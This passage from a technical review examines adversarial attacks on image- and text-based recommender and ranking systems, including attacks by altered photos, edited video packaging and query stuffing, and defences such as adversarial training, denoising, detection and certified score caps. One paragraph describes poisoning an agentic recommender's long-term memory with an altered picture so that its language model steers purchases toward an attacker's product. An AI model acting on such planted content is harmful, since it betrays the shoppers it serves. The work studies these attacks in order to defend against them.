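Cohen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the public extractor but could see only the positions of products, not the ranker's weights or scores. The attacker uploaded slightly different versions of a photo and used the changes in position to estimate which features raised the score. This required about 640 uploads per product and succeeded for 27% of the electronics pairs and 53% of the clothing pairs. Small differences in rank can therefore help the attacker even if shoppers never notice them. All of these attacks used an ordinary ResNet50, so they show how sensitive the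 ranker was but not how well they would have worked against a hardened extractor.

### One photo and many users

A product has one photo but a different score for each user. The same change in the photo's features can raise the score for one user and lower it for another, because their tastes θ differ. The visual bias β′ is the same for everyone, so movement along it adds the same amount to every user's score, though the personal part of the score can cancel that gain.

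Suppose the user with weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.25) uses the same shop as someone with the opposite taste, whose weights are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.25). The same visual bias, (0.2, 0.2, 0), applies to both. If an altered photo raises the first two features by 1 each, the personal part of each user's score stays the same, but the visual bias raises both scores by 0.4.

Averaged over all users, the score changes by (Eᵀθ̄ + β′)ᵀΔφ, where θ̄ is the average of the users' taste vectors and β′ is the visual bias. If tastes point in many directions, θ̄ is short and only the visual bias can raise the average score much. If many users like similar looks, a single photo can appeal to most of them.

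Experimental results differ on how easy this is. Cohen and colleagues found that raising a product's score for one randomly chosen user lowered it for many others. They had more success when they targeted users for whom the product already ranked fairly high. With access to only the top 1% of each ranking, they altered one photo and moved the product into the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users, or about 2,000 of the 127,055 people in the dataset.

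Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, found much broader gains on short-video platforms. They studied new uploads, which a ranker scores from the cover picture, title and video frames. Their attack searches edits any creator could make, such as a caption on the cover or extra hashtags, and aims each video at a group of users with unrelated interests. With one image and text encoder, the edits moved a video up the rankings by an average of 32.0 percentage points of the catalogue for users in the target group, and by 25.6 points for users outside the target groups.

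Most of this gain did not depend on the target group's interests. When Wang and colleagues ran the same search with random words, the videos still rose by 25.7 points. The ranker seems to have placed videos with certain visible edits higher for nearly everyone, much as a visual bias would, although this ranker was not VBPR.

The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured average position, which can improve for many users without bringing a product near the top, while Cohen and colleagues counted only top-20 places in a far larger catalogue. In the video experiment, the share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. The top 500 was about 2.5% of the 19,738 videos.

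### What retraining changes

The limit on Δs assumes that the ranker's weights stay fixed. If the shop retrains the ranker on altered photos, the weights change from w to w′, the features from φ to φ′, and the part of the score that does not depend on photos from n to n′. The total change is then

Δs = (n′ − n) + (w′ − w)ᵀφ + w′ᵀ(φ′ − φ)

Only the last term shrinks with the feature displacement. The middle term multiplies the change in the weights by the whole feature vector. If φ has a length of 20 and the weights shift by 0.01 in its direction, the score changes by 0.2. The middle term also applies to products whose photos nobody altered, so their scores can change too.

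The altered photos affect the new weights through the training pairs. Each pair changes β′ by an amount proportional to

σ(s₂ − s₁) · (φ₁ − φ₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the chosen and the unchosen product, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All users share E and β′, so a correction from one shopper's purchases affects everyone's ranking.

This mechanism can work against the seller. A rarely bought sandal mostly appears in training as the unchosen product. If an altered photo raises its score from 1 below the chosen product's to 1 above, σ rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The correction that lowers the sandal's score relative to the chosen product is then almost three times as strong.

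Retraining can also make a temporary gain last. If the altered photo puts the sandal on more lists before the next retraining, some shoppers may click on it or buy it. The shop would record these as genuine interactions, and the retrained ranker could rank the sandal higher because of them, even after the shop replaces the photo with a clean copy.

With a hardened extractor, an altered photo changes each correction only slightly. These small changes can add up over a long training run, but it isn't clear that they would favour the seller.

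Anelli and colleagues trained a new ranker after every attack. With a hardened extractor, VBPR's hit ratio on Amazon Men was nearly the same no matter how far the attack had moved the features. This result fits a change in the weights, or some other difference between the runs, better than it fits the last term in the formula.

A simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would first give the altered photos to the ranker trained on clean ones, to isolate the effect of displacement. They would then retrain the ranker and measure how much more the ranking changed.

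### Attacks through other inputs

Many rankers also use titles, descriptions and past behaviour. For a ranker that adds up a weighted image part and a weighted text part, with τ as the feature vector of the text, the limit becomes

|Δs| ≤ ‖w_image‖ · ‖Δφ‖ + ‖w_text‖ · ‖Δτ‖

Hardening the image extractor reduces only the first product. Even if the photo's features did not move, a seller could still change the ranking through the text.

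The video experiments show that this can be the easier route. Wang and colleagues passed every upload through a simulated platform that compressed, resized and sometimes cropped it. A pixel attack with full knowledge of the model had put videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users, but after this processing the figure fell to 0.6%. Edits to covers, titles and hashtags still worked. Hiding the cover text from the ranker reduced their average gain only from 33.2 to 29.6 points, because the titles and hashtags still had an effect. The attacker could test these edits against the ranker's exact output, which real creators can rarely do, but edits chosen on a substitute model still gained 24.0 points.

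*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that learns what shoppers like from the purchase histories of 10% of users, then uses an image generator to produce a new version of a photo to match those preferences. The attacker needs no fake accounts and no knowledge of the extractor or the ranker. The new photo still passes through the extractor, but the generator has no fixed pixel budget, so its changes may fall outside those that adversarial training covers.

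On Amazon Men, the attack put products with very few purchases in the top five for 2.05% of VBPR's users, compared with 0.24% for the best competing attack. Against AMR, whose training hardens the ranker, the figures were 0.95% and 0.49%. Ling and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for unaltered photos, so the size of the attack's effect is uncertain. They also did not test a hardened extractor.

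It is also unclear how much the interaction data contributed. When Ling and colleagues switched off the part of the attack that uses shoppers' tastes, the generated photos still reached the top five for 0.82% of users. An attack trained only on Tradesy data reached 1.88% on Amazon Men, almost as much as one trained on Amazon's own data. Passing a photo through an image generator may therefore account for much of the effect.

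*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack on an agentic recommender, which uses a language model to plan purchases and keeps a long-term memory of each user that can include pictures they have uploaded. The attacker alters an ordinary-looking picture, such as a photo of a room, so that the system stores it and retrieves it when the user later asks for something related. The retrieved picture then steers the plan towards the attacker's product. The product's own photo and features stay the same, so hardening the extractor that processes product photos would not address the attack.

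The limit on Δs does not limit how much the output of such a system can change. The system retrieves only a few memories for each request, so a small change in the features can shift the similarity enough to determine whether the altered picture is among them. If it is, the language model may write an entirely different plan.

In a simulated shop, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in about 85% of cases. Adversarial training of the retrieval step lowered this to 55%, and Qian's own defence, which cleans uploaded pictures and checks how much each memory changes the plan, lowered it to about 10%. Qian estimates that about 5% of the matches may have been products that suited the request anyway. The attack depends on getting the altered picture into a shopper's memory, for example through shared content, which is harder for a seller than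 changing a product photo. Qian did not test it on a working platform, where a memory could hold millions of items and the altered picture would compete with more items.

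## What protects the ranking itself, and at what cost?

A shop can defend a ranking by training the ranker on altered features, by cleaning photos before they reach the extractor, or by capping how much a seller's material can add to a score. Training the ranker this way has worked well in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and it usually makes recommendations less accurate. Cleaning works against attackers who don't account for it, but an attacker who knows about it has an obvious way to respond. A cap comes with a proof, but only for the inputs it applies to.

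### Adversarial training under a ranking loss

AMR, the hardened version of VBPR in the recommender experiments, keeps VBPR's scoring rule and changes only the training. It adapts a method for recommenders without images, whose loss *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) gives as the ordinary ranking loss plus a weighted copy of the same loss under perturbation. For a user who chose product 1 and not product 2, AMR's version is

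−ln σ(s₁ − s₂) − λ·ln σ(s₁′ − s₂′)

Here σ is the logistic function, s₁ and s₂ are the scores on clean features, and λ is a weight. s₁′ and s₂′ are the scores after a single gradient step has moved the feature vectors by a distance of up to ε. The loss uses no class labels and depends only on how far the chosen product scores above the other.

VBPR's score is linear in the features, with weights w = Eᵀθ + β′ for each user. For one user and one pair of products, the worst perturbation therefore lowers the chosen product's score by ε‖w‖ and raises the other's by the same amount:

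s₁′ − s₂′ = s₁ − s₂ − 2ε‖w‖

In the invented example, the running shoe scored 2.5 and the sandal 1.2, and the user's weights had a length of 0.75. If the user had chosen the running shoe, the clean loss would be ln(1 + exp(−1.3)) = 0.24. With ε = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 1.3 to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.46. Training can reduce this loss by widening the gap or shortening the weights. Shorter weights directly lower the limit on how far an altered photo can move a score, but they also make unaltered photos count for less, which is one reason to expect a loss of accuracy.

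*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* reports that the original method, for recommenders without images, reduced the effect of single-step perturbations on accuracy by up to 88%. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that it did not stop multi-step attacks. The method perturbs the user and product vectors together, and their dot product p·q is not linear when both change, so a single step can miss the worst case.

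AMR perturbs features instead of pixels for practical reasons. Perturbing pixels would require training the extractor and the ranker together. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* explains that purchase data are so sparse that the extractor would then overfit. Each update of the ranker would also require updating the whole extractor, which takes much longer.

The drawback is that the feature budget is not tied to how far a pixel attack can move the features. In *Denoise to Protect*, Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained AMR with a budget of 1. In the earlier Amazon Men experiments, PGD at 4/255 typically moved an ordinary extractor's features by 8.7, far more than such training prepares a ranker for. It moved an adversarially trained extractor's features by only 0.26, so adversarial training of the extractor should complement AMR, but Anelli and colleagues' results for the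 combination were too erratic to confirm this.

### Coordinating image and text perturbations

Many rankers use text as well as images, and an attacker can alter both. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) found that combining image and text attacks is less effective than it could be, because different users dominate the image and text gradients. If one group of shoppers responds mainly to photos and another to descriptions, the best change to the photo moves the product towards the first group's tastes, while the best change to the text moves it towards the second group's. Training a ranker on such a poorly coordinated attack could leave it unprepared for a better coordinated one.

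Their method, UAT-MC (Untargeted Adversarial Training with Multimodal Coordination), therefore gives the simulated attacker an additional objective. During training, the attacker maximises

L′ + α·[cos(g₁ᵛ, g₁ᵗ) + cos(g₂ᵛ, g₂ᵗ)]

L′ is the ranking loss on perturbed features. The vectors gᵛ and gᵗ are its gradients for the image and text perturbations, with subscript 1 for the chosen product and 2 for the other. Each cosine is highest when its two gradients point the same way. As in AMR, the ranker minimizes the clean loss plus λ times the perturbed loss. The shop cannot know which product a seller will promote, so the training is untargeted and perturbs every product.

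Xian and colleagues attacked products that had only five purchases, using ten-step PGD and full knowledge of the ranker. For VBPR with image and text features, the middle columns give the average share of users whose top 50 included the attacked product, before and after the attack. Recall is the share of users whose held-back purchase appeared in their top 10.

| Dataset | No defence | Training without coordination | UAT-MC | Recall, no defence | Recall, UAT-MC |
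|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 0.67% → 4.14% | 0.62% → 2.45% | 0.62% → 1.54% | 5.03% | 4.76% |
| Sports | 0.025% → 7.28% | 0.025% → 0.029% | 0.024% → 0.026% | 5.86% | 5.08% |
| Clothing | 0.036% → 1.44% | 0.031% → 0.31% | 0.030% → 0.038% | 3.84% | 3.33% |

On sports and clothing products, UAT-MC almost eliminated the attack's effect but reduced recall by about 13%. On baby products, it reduced recall by 5%, but the attack still more than doubled the target product's appearances.

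The reason for the improvement is unclear. Adding the coordination term to the attack on undefended baby products raised the share of users reached only from 4.11% to 4.14%. Such a small increase in the attack's strength probably does not explain the much better protection on clothing.

The attacks also changed the stored feature vectors directly, by up to 10% of each vector's length, instead of changing the photos or descriptions. How far a seller's real edits would move the features depends on the extractor. They may move them by much more than 10%, and the later experiments on short videos suggest that they do.

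### Cleaning photos and detecting altered ones

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the extractor processes the photo, so the shop can keep its existing extractor and ranker. The Adversarial Image Denoiser in *Denoise to Protect* is a network d that estimates the perturbation in a photo and subtracts it, giving the cleaned photo x̂ = x′ − d(x′). Merra and colleagues trained it to minimise

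‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖ + η · average over users of (s(x) − s(x̂))²

where x is the original photo and s(x) is the score that its features give the product for one user. The feature term covers directions that the ranker may ignore, while the score term concentrates on those that affect the ranking. Training used only the feature term (η = 0) for the first 50 passes and both terms for the next 50.

The denoiser was tested with VBPR against two attacks on the score, the insider attack by Liu and Larson and a faster one by Cohen and colleagues that uses only the signs of the gradient. On Amazon Men, a one-step insider attack raised the score of the attacked products by an average of 2.22 without a defence, 2.24 with AMR and 0.56 with the denoiser. For the sign attack, the figures were 2.24, 2.51 and 1.00. With the denoiser, score changes also stayed small when the attacks used larger budgets and more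 steps.

The effect on rankings was less consistent. Merra and colleagues measured the relative change in how often the attacked products appeared in the top 50, then divided the change with a defence by the change without one. A ratio below 1 means that the defence helped. Under the insider attack on Amazon Men, the ratio was 0.09 for the denoiser and 0.43 for AMR. Under the sign attack on data from Pinterest, it was 3.3 for the denoiser and 11.9 for AMR, which they attribute to the attack having little effect there even without a defence. The test set was also small, with about 20 products per dataset, because they used 80% of the 200 attacked products for training and 10% for validation.

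*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a denoiser with a detector. The denoiser is trained to produce photos whose ResNet50 features match those of the clean photo at three stages before the final output. The detector compares each photo with its denoised version. A large distance between the two suggests an attack, because denoising should barely change a clean photo.

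Their attacker wants to spoil recommendations in general, not to promote one product. The main measure is how often the product that a user had chosen appears in the top 10 when the ranker compares it with 100 others. Guessing would score about 10%. The results for VBPR on Amazon Men were:

| Defence | Clean photos | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| AMR | 42.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
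| Denoiser | 42.6% | 41.0% | 8.9% |
| Denoiser and random resizing | 42.6% | 40.9% | 27.2% |

The denoiser barely harms the ranking on clean photos and removes nearly all of the damage from FGSM, but under PGD the ranking is still no better than guessing. Most of the recovery from PGD comes from shrinking each photo by a random amount and padding it back to its original size.

These figures provide little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Merra and colleagues made their attacked photos before they trained the denoiser, so the perturbations could not take it into account. In the tests in the table, Yin and colleagues likewise computed the perturbations on the recommender without the denoiser. An adaptive attacker would treat the denoiser, the extractor and the ranker as a single network and run PGD through all three, averaging the gradients over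 many random resizings. The denoiser is a neural network, so anyone who has its weights can compute its gradients. Merra and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might break their defence and leave those attacks to future work.

Detection would also produce many false alarms, because most uploads are unaltered. On a test set of half clean and half altered photos from Amazon Men, the detector was right 94.6% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 88.3% at 8/255. Suppose it is right 88.3% of the time for both kinds of photo and one upload in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 uploads, the detector would catch about 88 of the 100 altered photos and wrongly flag about 11,700 clean ones. A shop could not reject every flagged photo, but it might use the flags to decide which photos to inspect.

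### Re-encoding stops pixel attacks but not visible edits

Platforms already compress and resize uploads, which crudely cleans them. Wang and colleagues nearly stopped a pixel attack on short videos by simulating such a platform. Their simulation compressed each upload as video at varying quality, scaled it to a width of 540 to 1,080 pixels, cropped it half of the time and applied JPEG compression.

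That result probably overstates how well re-encoding protects the ranking, because the pixel attack does not seem to have been designed to survive it. When Wang and colleagues searched for visible edits, they averaged each edit's effect over several random encodings, which favoured edits that survived. A pixel attack designed in the same way might keep more of its effect. An online shop may also process photos less heavily than a video platform, and Liu found that image compression alone did not remove the danger of item promotion.

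Captions, stickers and hashtags survive re-encoding because viewers have to be able to read them afterwards. Edits to the cover and title, which Wang and colleagues call the packaging, gained 29.2 percentile points on the ranker used for most of the defence tests, which also takes frames from the video as input. That is nearly as much as the 32.0 points gained in the attack experiment described earlier. In a pilot study, text on the cover and hashtags in the title each gained 15 to 20 points, and about 30 together. Improving the cover's appearance alone gained nothing.

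### What robust training cost on short videos

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of a defence mainly by NDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten. The test holds back one video that each user watched. If the ranker places it at position r within the top ten, the user contributes

1 / log₂(1 + r)

and otherwise zero. Position 1 counts as 1, position 3 as 0.5 and position 10 as about 0.29, and NDCG@10 is the average over users. The held-back videos in this measure are established ones, which already have viewers. For new videos, the table gives recall, the share of cases in which the held-back video appears in the user's top 100. Reach is the share of targeted users who have the attacked video in their top 500.

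| Ranker | NDCG@10 | Recall, new videos | Gain from edits (points) | Reach before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0475 | 11.3% | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 14.9% | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 14.2% | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 11.4% | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% |
| Video frames only | 0.0210 | 17.0% | 0.0 | 2.9% → 2.9% |

AMR removed nearly all of the gain but reduced NDCG@10 by 36%. UAT-MC reduced it by 13% but left more than half of the gain. Both used a feature budget of 0.1, and quality collapsed with larger budgets. A hardened encoder such as Robust CLIP would probably not have helped much, because a caption across a cover changes the pixels more than any small budget allows.

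Both methods improved recall for new videos, so the losses were on established ones. This makes sense if packaging helps the ranker represent videos with viewing data but distorts its representation of videos nobody has watched.

How well AMR and UAT-MC work also depends heavily on the budget. On the ranker where edits had gained 32.0 points, Wang and colleagues chose a budget of 0.02 to preserve accuracy. NDCG@10 fell by only about 3%, but the defenses gave almost no protection, since edits still gained 30.4 points with AMR and 30.2 with UAT-MC.

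Strategic training, Wang and colleagues' own attempt to make robust training work, uses actual edits instead of perturbing features within a budget. They prepared 12 edited versions for each of 8,000 pairs of a video and an audience. Every few passes through the data, they use the ranker to find the version whose score currently rises most, and training pushes the audience's average score for that version back towards the original score. An earlier form of the method penalised only increases, and the ranker learned to mark down anything that looked edited, so creators who had merely repeated their own title on the cover lost 39.6 points.

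Another test used keywords and fonts that had not appeared in strategic training. These edits gained 17.9 points without a defence, 18.9 with AMR, 19.5 with UAT-MC and 10.0 with strategic training. Wang and colleagues conclude that AMR and UAT-MC give no protection against unseen edits, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Neither method trains on edits, so all edits are new to them, and changing the keywords and fonts should not raise the gain under AMR from 2.4 points to 18.9. Wang and colleagues do not report which ranker or budget they used in this test. If the budget was 0.02, the training was too weak to help against any edits, not just unseen ones.

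Robust training sometimes reduces ranking quality only slightly. On a ranker that also learns a separate vector for each established video, strategic training cut the gain from 20.5 points to 4.8 and lowered NDCG@10 by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0524. The trade-off therefore depends on what other information the ranker has.

### Capping what the packaging can add

The ranker in the last row of the table reads only the video frames, so edits to the packaging cannot affect it. It ranks new videos better than any of the other rankers but ranks established videos poorly, so a platform can use it for new videos and keep its ordinary ranker for established ones.

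Wang and colleagues call their version Evidence-First Ranking. For each new video, it takes 16 frames spread over the whole length, blurs any text it detects in them and averages their features. A small network turns the average into a vector v of length 1. Each user also has a vector h of length 1, and the score from the frames alone is h·v. The packaging may then add a limited correction:

s = h·(v + γ·g·r)

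The vector r comes from the cover, title and hashtags, and the system rescales it whenever its length would exceed 1. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to be low when the cover, title and hashtags do not match the frames. The platform chooses γ.

The certificate follows in one line. The packaging changes the score by γ·g·(h·r). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, h·r is at most ‖h‖·‖r‖ in absolute value, which is at most 1, and g is at most 1. So

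|s − h·v| ≤ γ

for every possible cover and title. Adversarial training of an extractor tries to keep the feature displacement small, whereas this bound holds however far the packaging's features move.

The bound is measured from the score that the frames alone would give. If that score is 0.30 and γ is 0.02, packaging can move the video's score to anywhere between 0.28 and 0.32. A creator whose original packaging gave 0.29 could therefore gain 0.03 from an edit, and the largest possible gain is 2γ. Wang and colleagues also write that no edit can move a score by more than γ, which is slightly too strong.

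Turning this into a limit on rank requires percentiles, because different models score new and established videos and their scores are not comparable. Each model ranks the whole catalogue, and the platform merges the lists by percentile, so a video in the top 3% according to its own model enters the merged list as a top 3% video. Raising a new video's score never worsens its percentile, so its rank for a given user is at best that of a new video with a score of h·v + γ. The platform can compute this rank for every user and average the results to find the largest gain that any packaging could achieve.

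| System | NDCG@10 | Recall, new videos | Measured gain (points) | Certified limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 11.3% | 29.2 | none |
| γ = 0 | 0.0454 | 16.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 17.0% | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 16.8% | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 15.6% | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 14.1% | 23.4 | 38.8 |

With γ = 0.02, the defence removed 81% of the gain, lowered NDCG@10 by 4% and raised recall for new videos by half. The certified limit of 7.5 points corresponds to about 1,480 places in a catalogue of 19,738 videos. It exceeds the measured gain partly because it assumes the best possible packaging for each user separately, while a real video has one cover and one title for everyone.

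Wang and colleagues fixed γ = 0.1 before seeing any results. At that setting the gain was 17.4 points, slightly more than with UAT-MC, though the system was still more accurate than UAT-MC on both measures. The headline figure of 81% comes from a setting that looks best in hindsight. Ignoring the packaging of new videos (γ = 0) does almost as well on recall and leaves nothing to exploit, so the packaging allowance adds very little in this dataset.

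The advantage for new videos also depends on the data. On a smaller dataset from another platform, with the same image encoder, the defence cut the gain from 31.6 to 5.0 points but left recall for new videos at 3.5%. With a different encoder, recall fell from 2.9% to 2.5%.

### Edits outside the certificate

The certificate does not cover changes to the video itself. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence and replaced part of a video with footage from a popular one. Replacing 5% of the video's length gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. They argue that a ranker should respond to such changes, since the video now contains different material, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem. The certificate also does not cover perturbed pixels in the frames or text that the detector fails to blur.

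It also applies only to new videos. Once a video has attracted viewers, it passes to the ordinary ranker, which uses the packaging. A creator could publish an honest cover and change it later, although by then the viewing history may affect the ranking more than the cover does. The experiments did not include audio or the second ranking stage that many platforms use.

The approach is harder to apply to an online shop, because a product photo has no underlying video. The seller uses the photo to promote the product, but it is also the main evidence about a new product. A shop could cap the photo's total contribution to the score in the same way, and the proof would still hold, but the shop would lose much of what makes photos useful for new listings. To keep both the proof and that usefulness, it would need evidence that the seller does not control, such as pictures taken by the shop or uploaded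 by customers.

### Certifying text rankings by random masking

Search engines that rank text can obtain a different kind of certificate without separating trusted from untrusted content. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides a random selection of a document's words, scores the rest, repeats this many times and averages the scores. An attacker who changes a few words affects only the masked copies in which at least one changed word is visible.

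Suppose a document has T words, the attacker changes R of them, and each copy shows k. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T−R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The other copies are the same as before the attack. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score can therefore rise by at most Δ. A document outside the top K cannot enter it if its average is more than Δ below that of the document at position K. This is the same kind of condition as for product rankings.

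The passages in one of their datasets average 58 words. If an attacker changes three words in a passage and each masked copy shows six, which is about 90% masking, Δ is 0.28. With 23 words visible, it is 0.79. Heavier masking gives a stronger guarantee, but the ranker must then score a document from very few words. Even then, the guarantee requires a gap of 0.28 between the scores at positions 10 and 11, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

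Liu and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying Δ by β, the average score of the copies that show a changed word. They estimate β by sampling, so the certificate is statistical at best. The printed theorem also multiplies by 1/C(T, k), which appears to count the probability of each mask twice. This factor is so small that, if applied as printed, almost any gap would pass. The reported rates are much lower than that, so the code may use a different formula. Still, their claim to certify more than 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to 30% of the text needs checking.

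The measured results do not depend on the theorem. On a standard search benchmark, stuffing a document with words from the query succeeded against 92.9% of targets when the ranker was undefended, 33.3% when 60% of the words were masked, and 11.9% when 90% were masked. Masking 60% of the words left NDCG@10 practically unchanged, at 71.5 compared with 71.2 without masking, on a scale of 0 to 100. The defense requires more computation because the ranker has to score dozens of copies of each document.

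Random masking could also protect photos against patches, which change a small part of the picture. It cannot certify anything against FGSM or PGD because they change nearly every pixel, so every masked copy would contain some of the perturbation.
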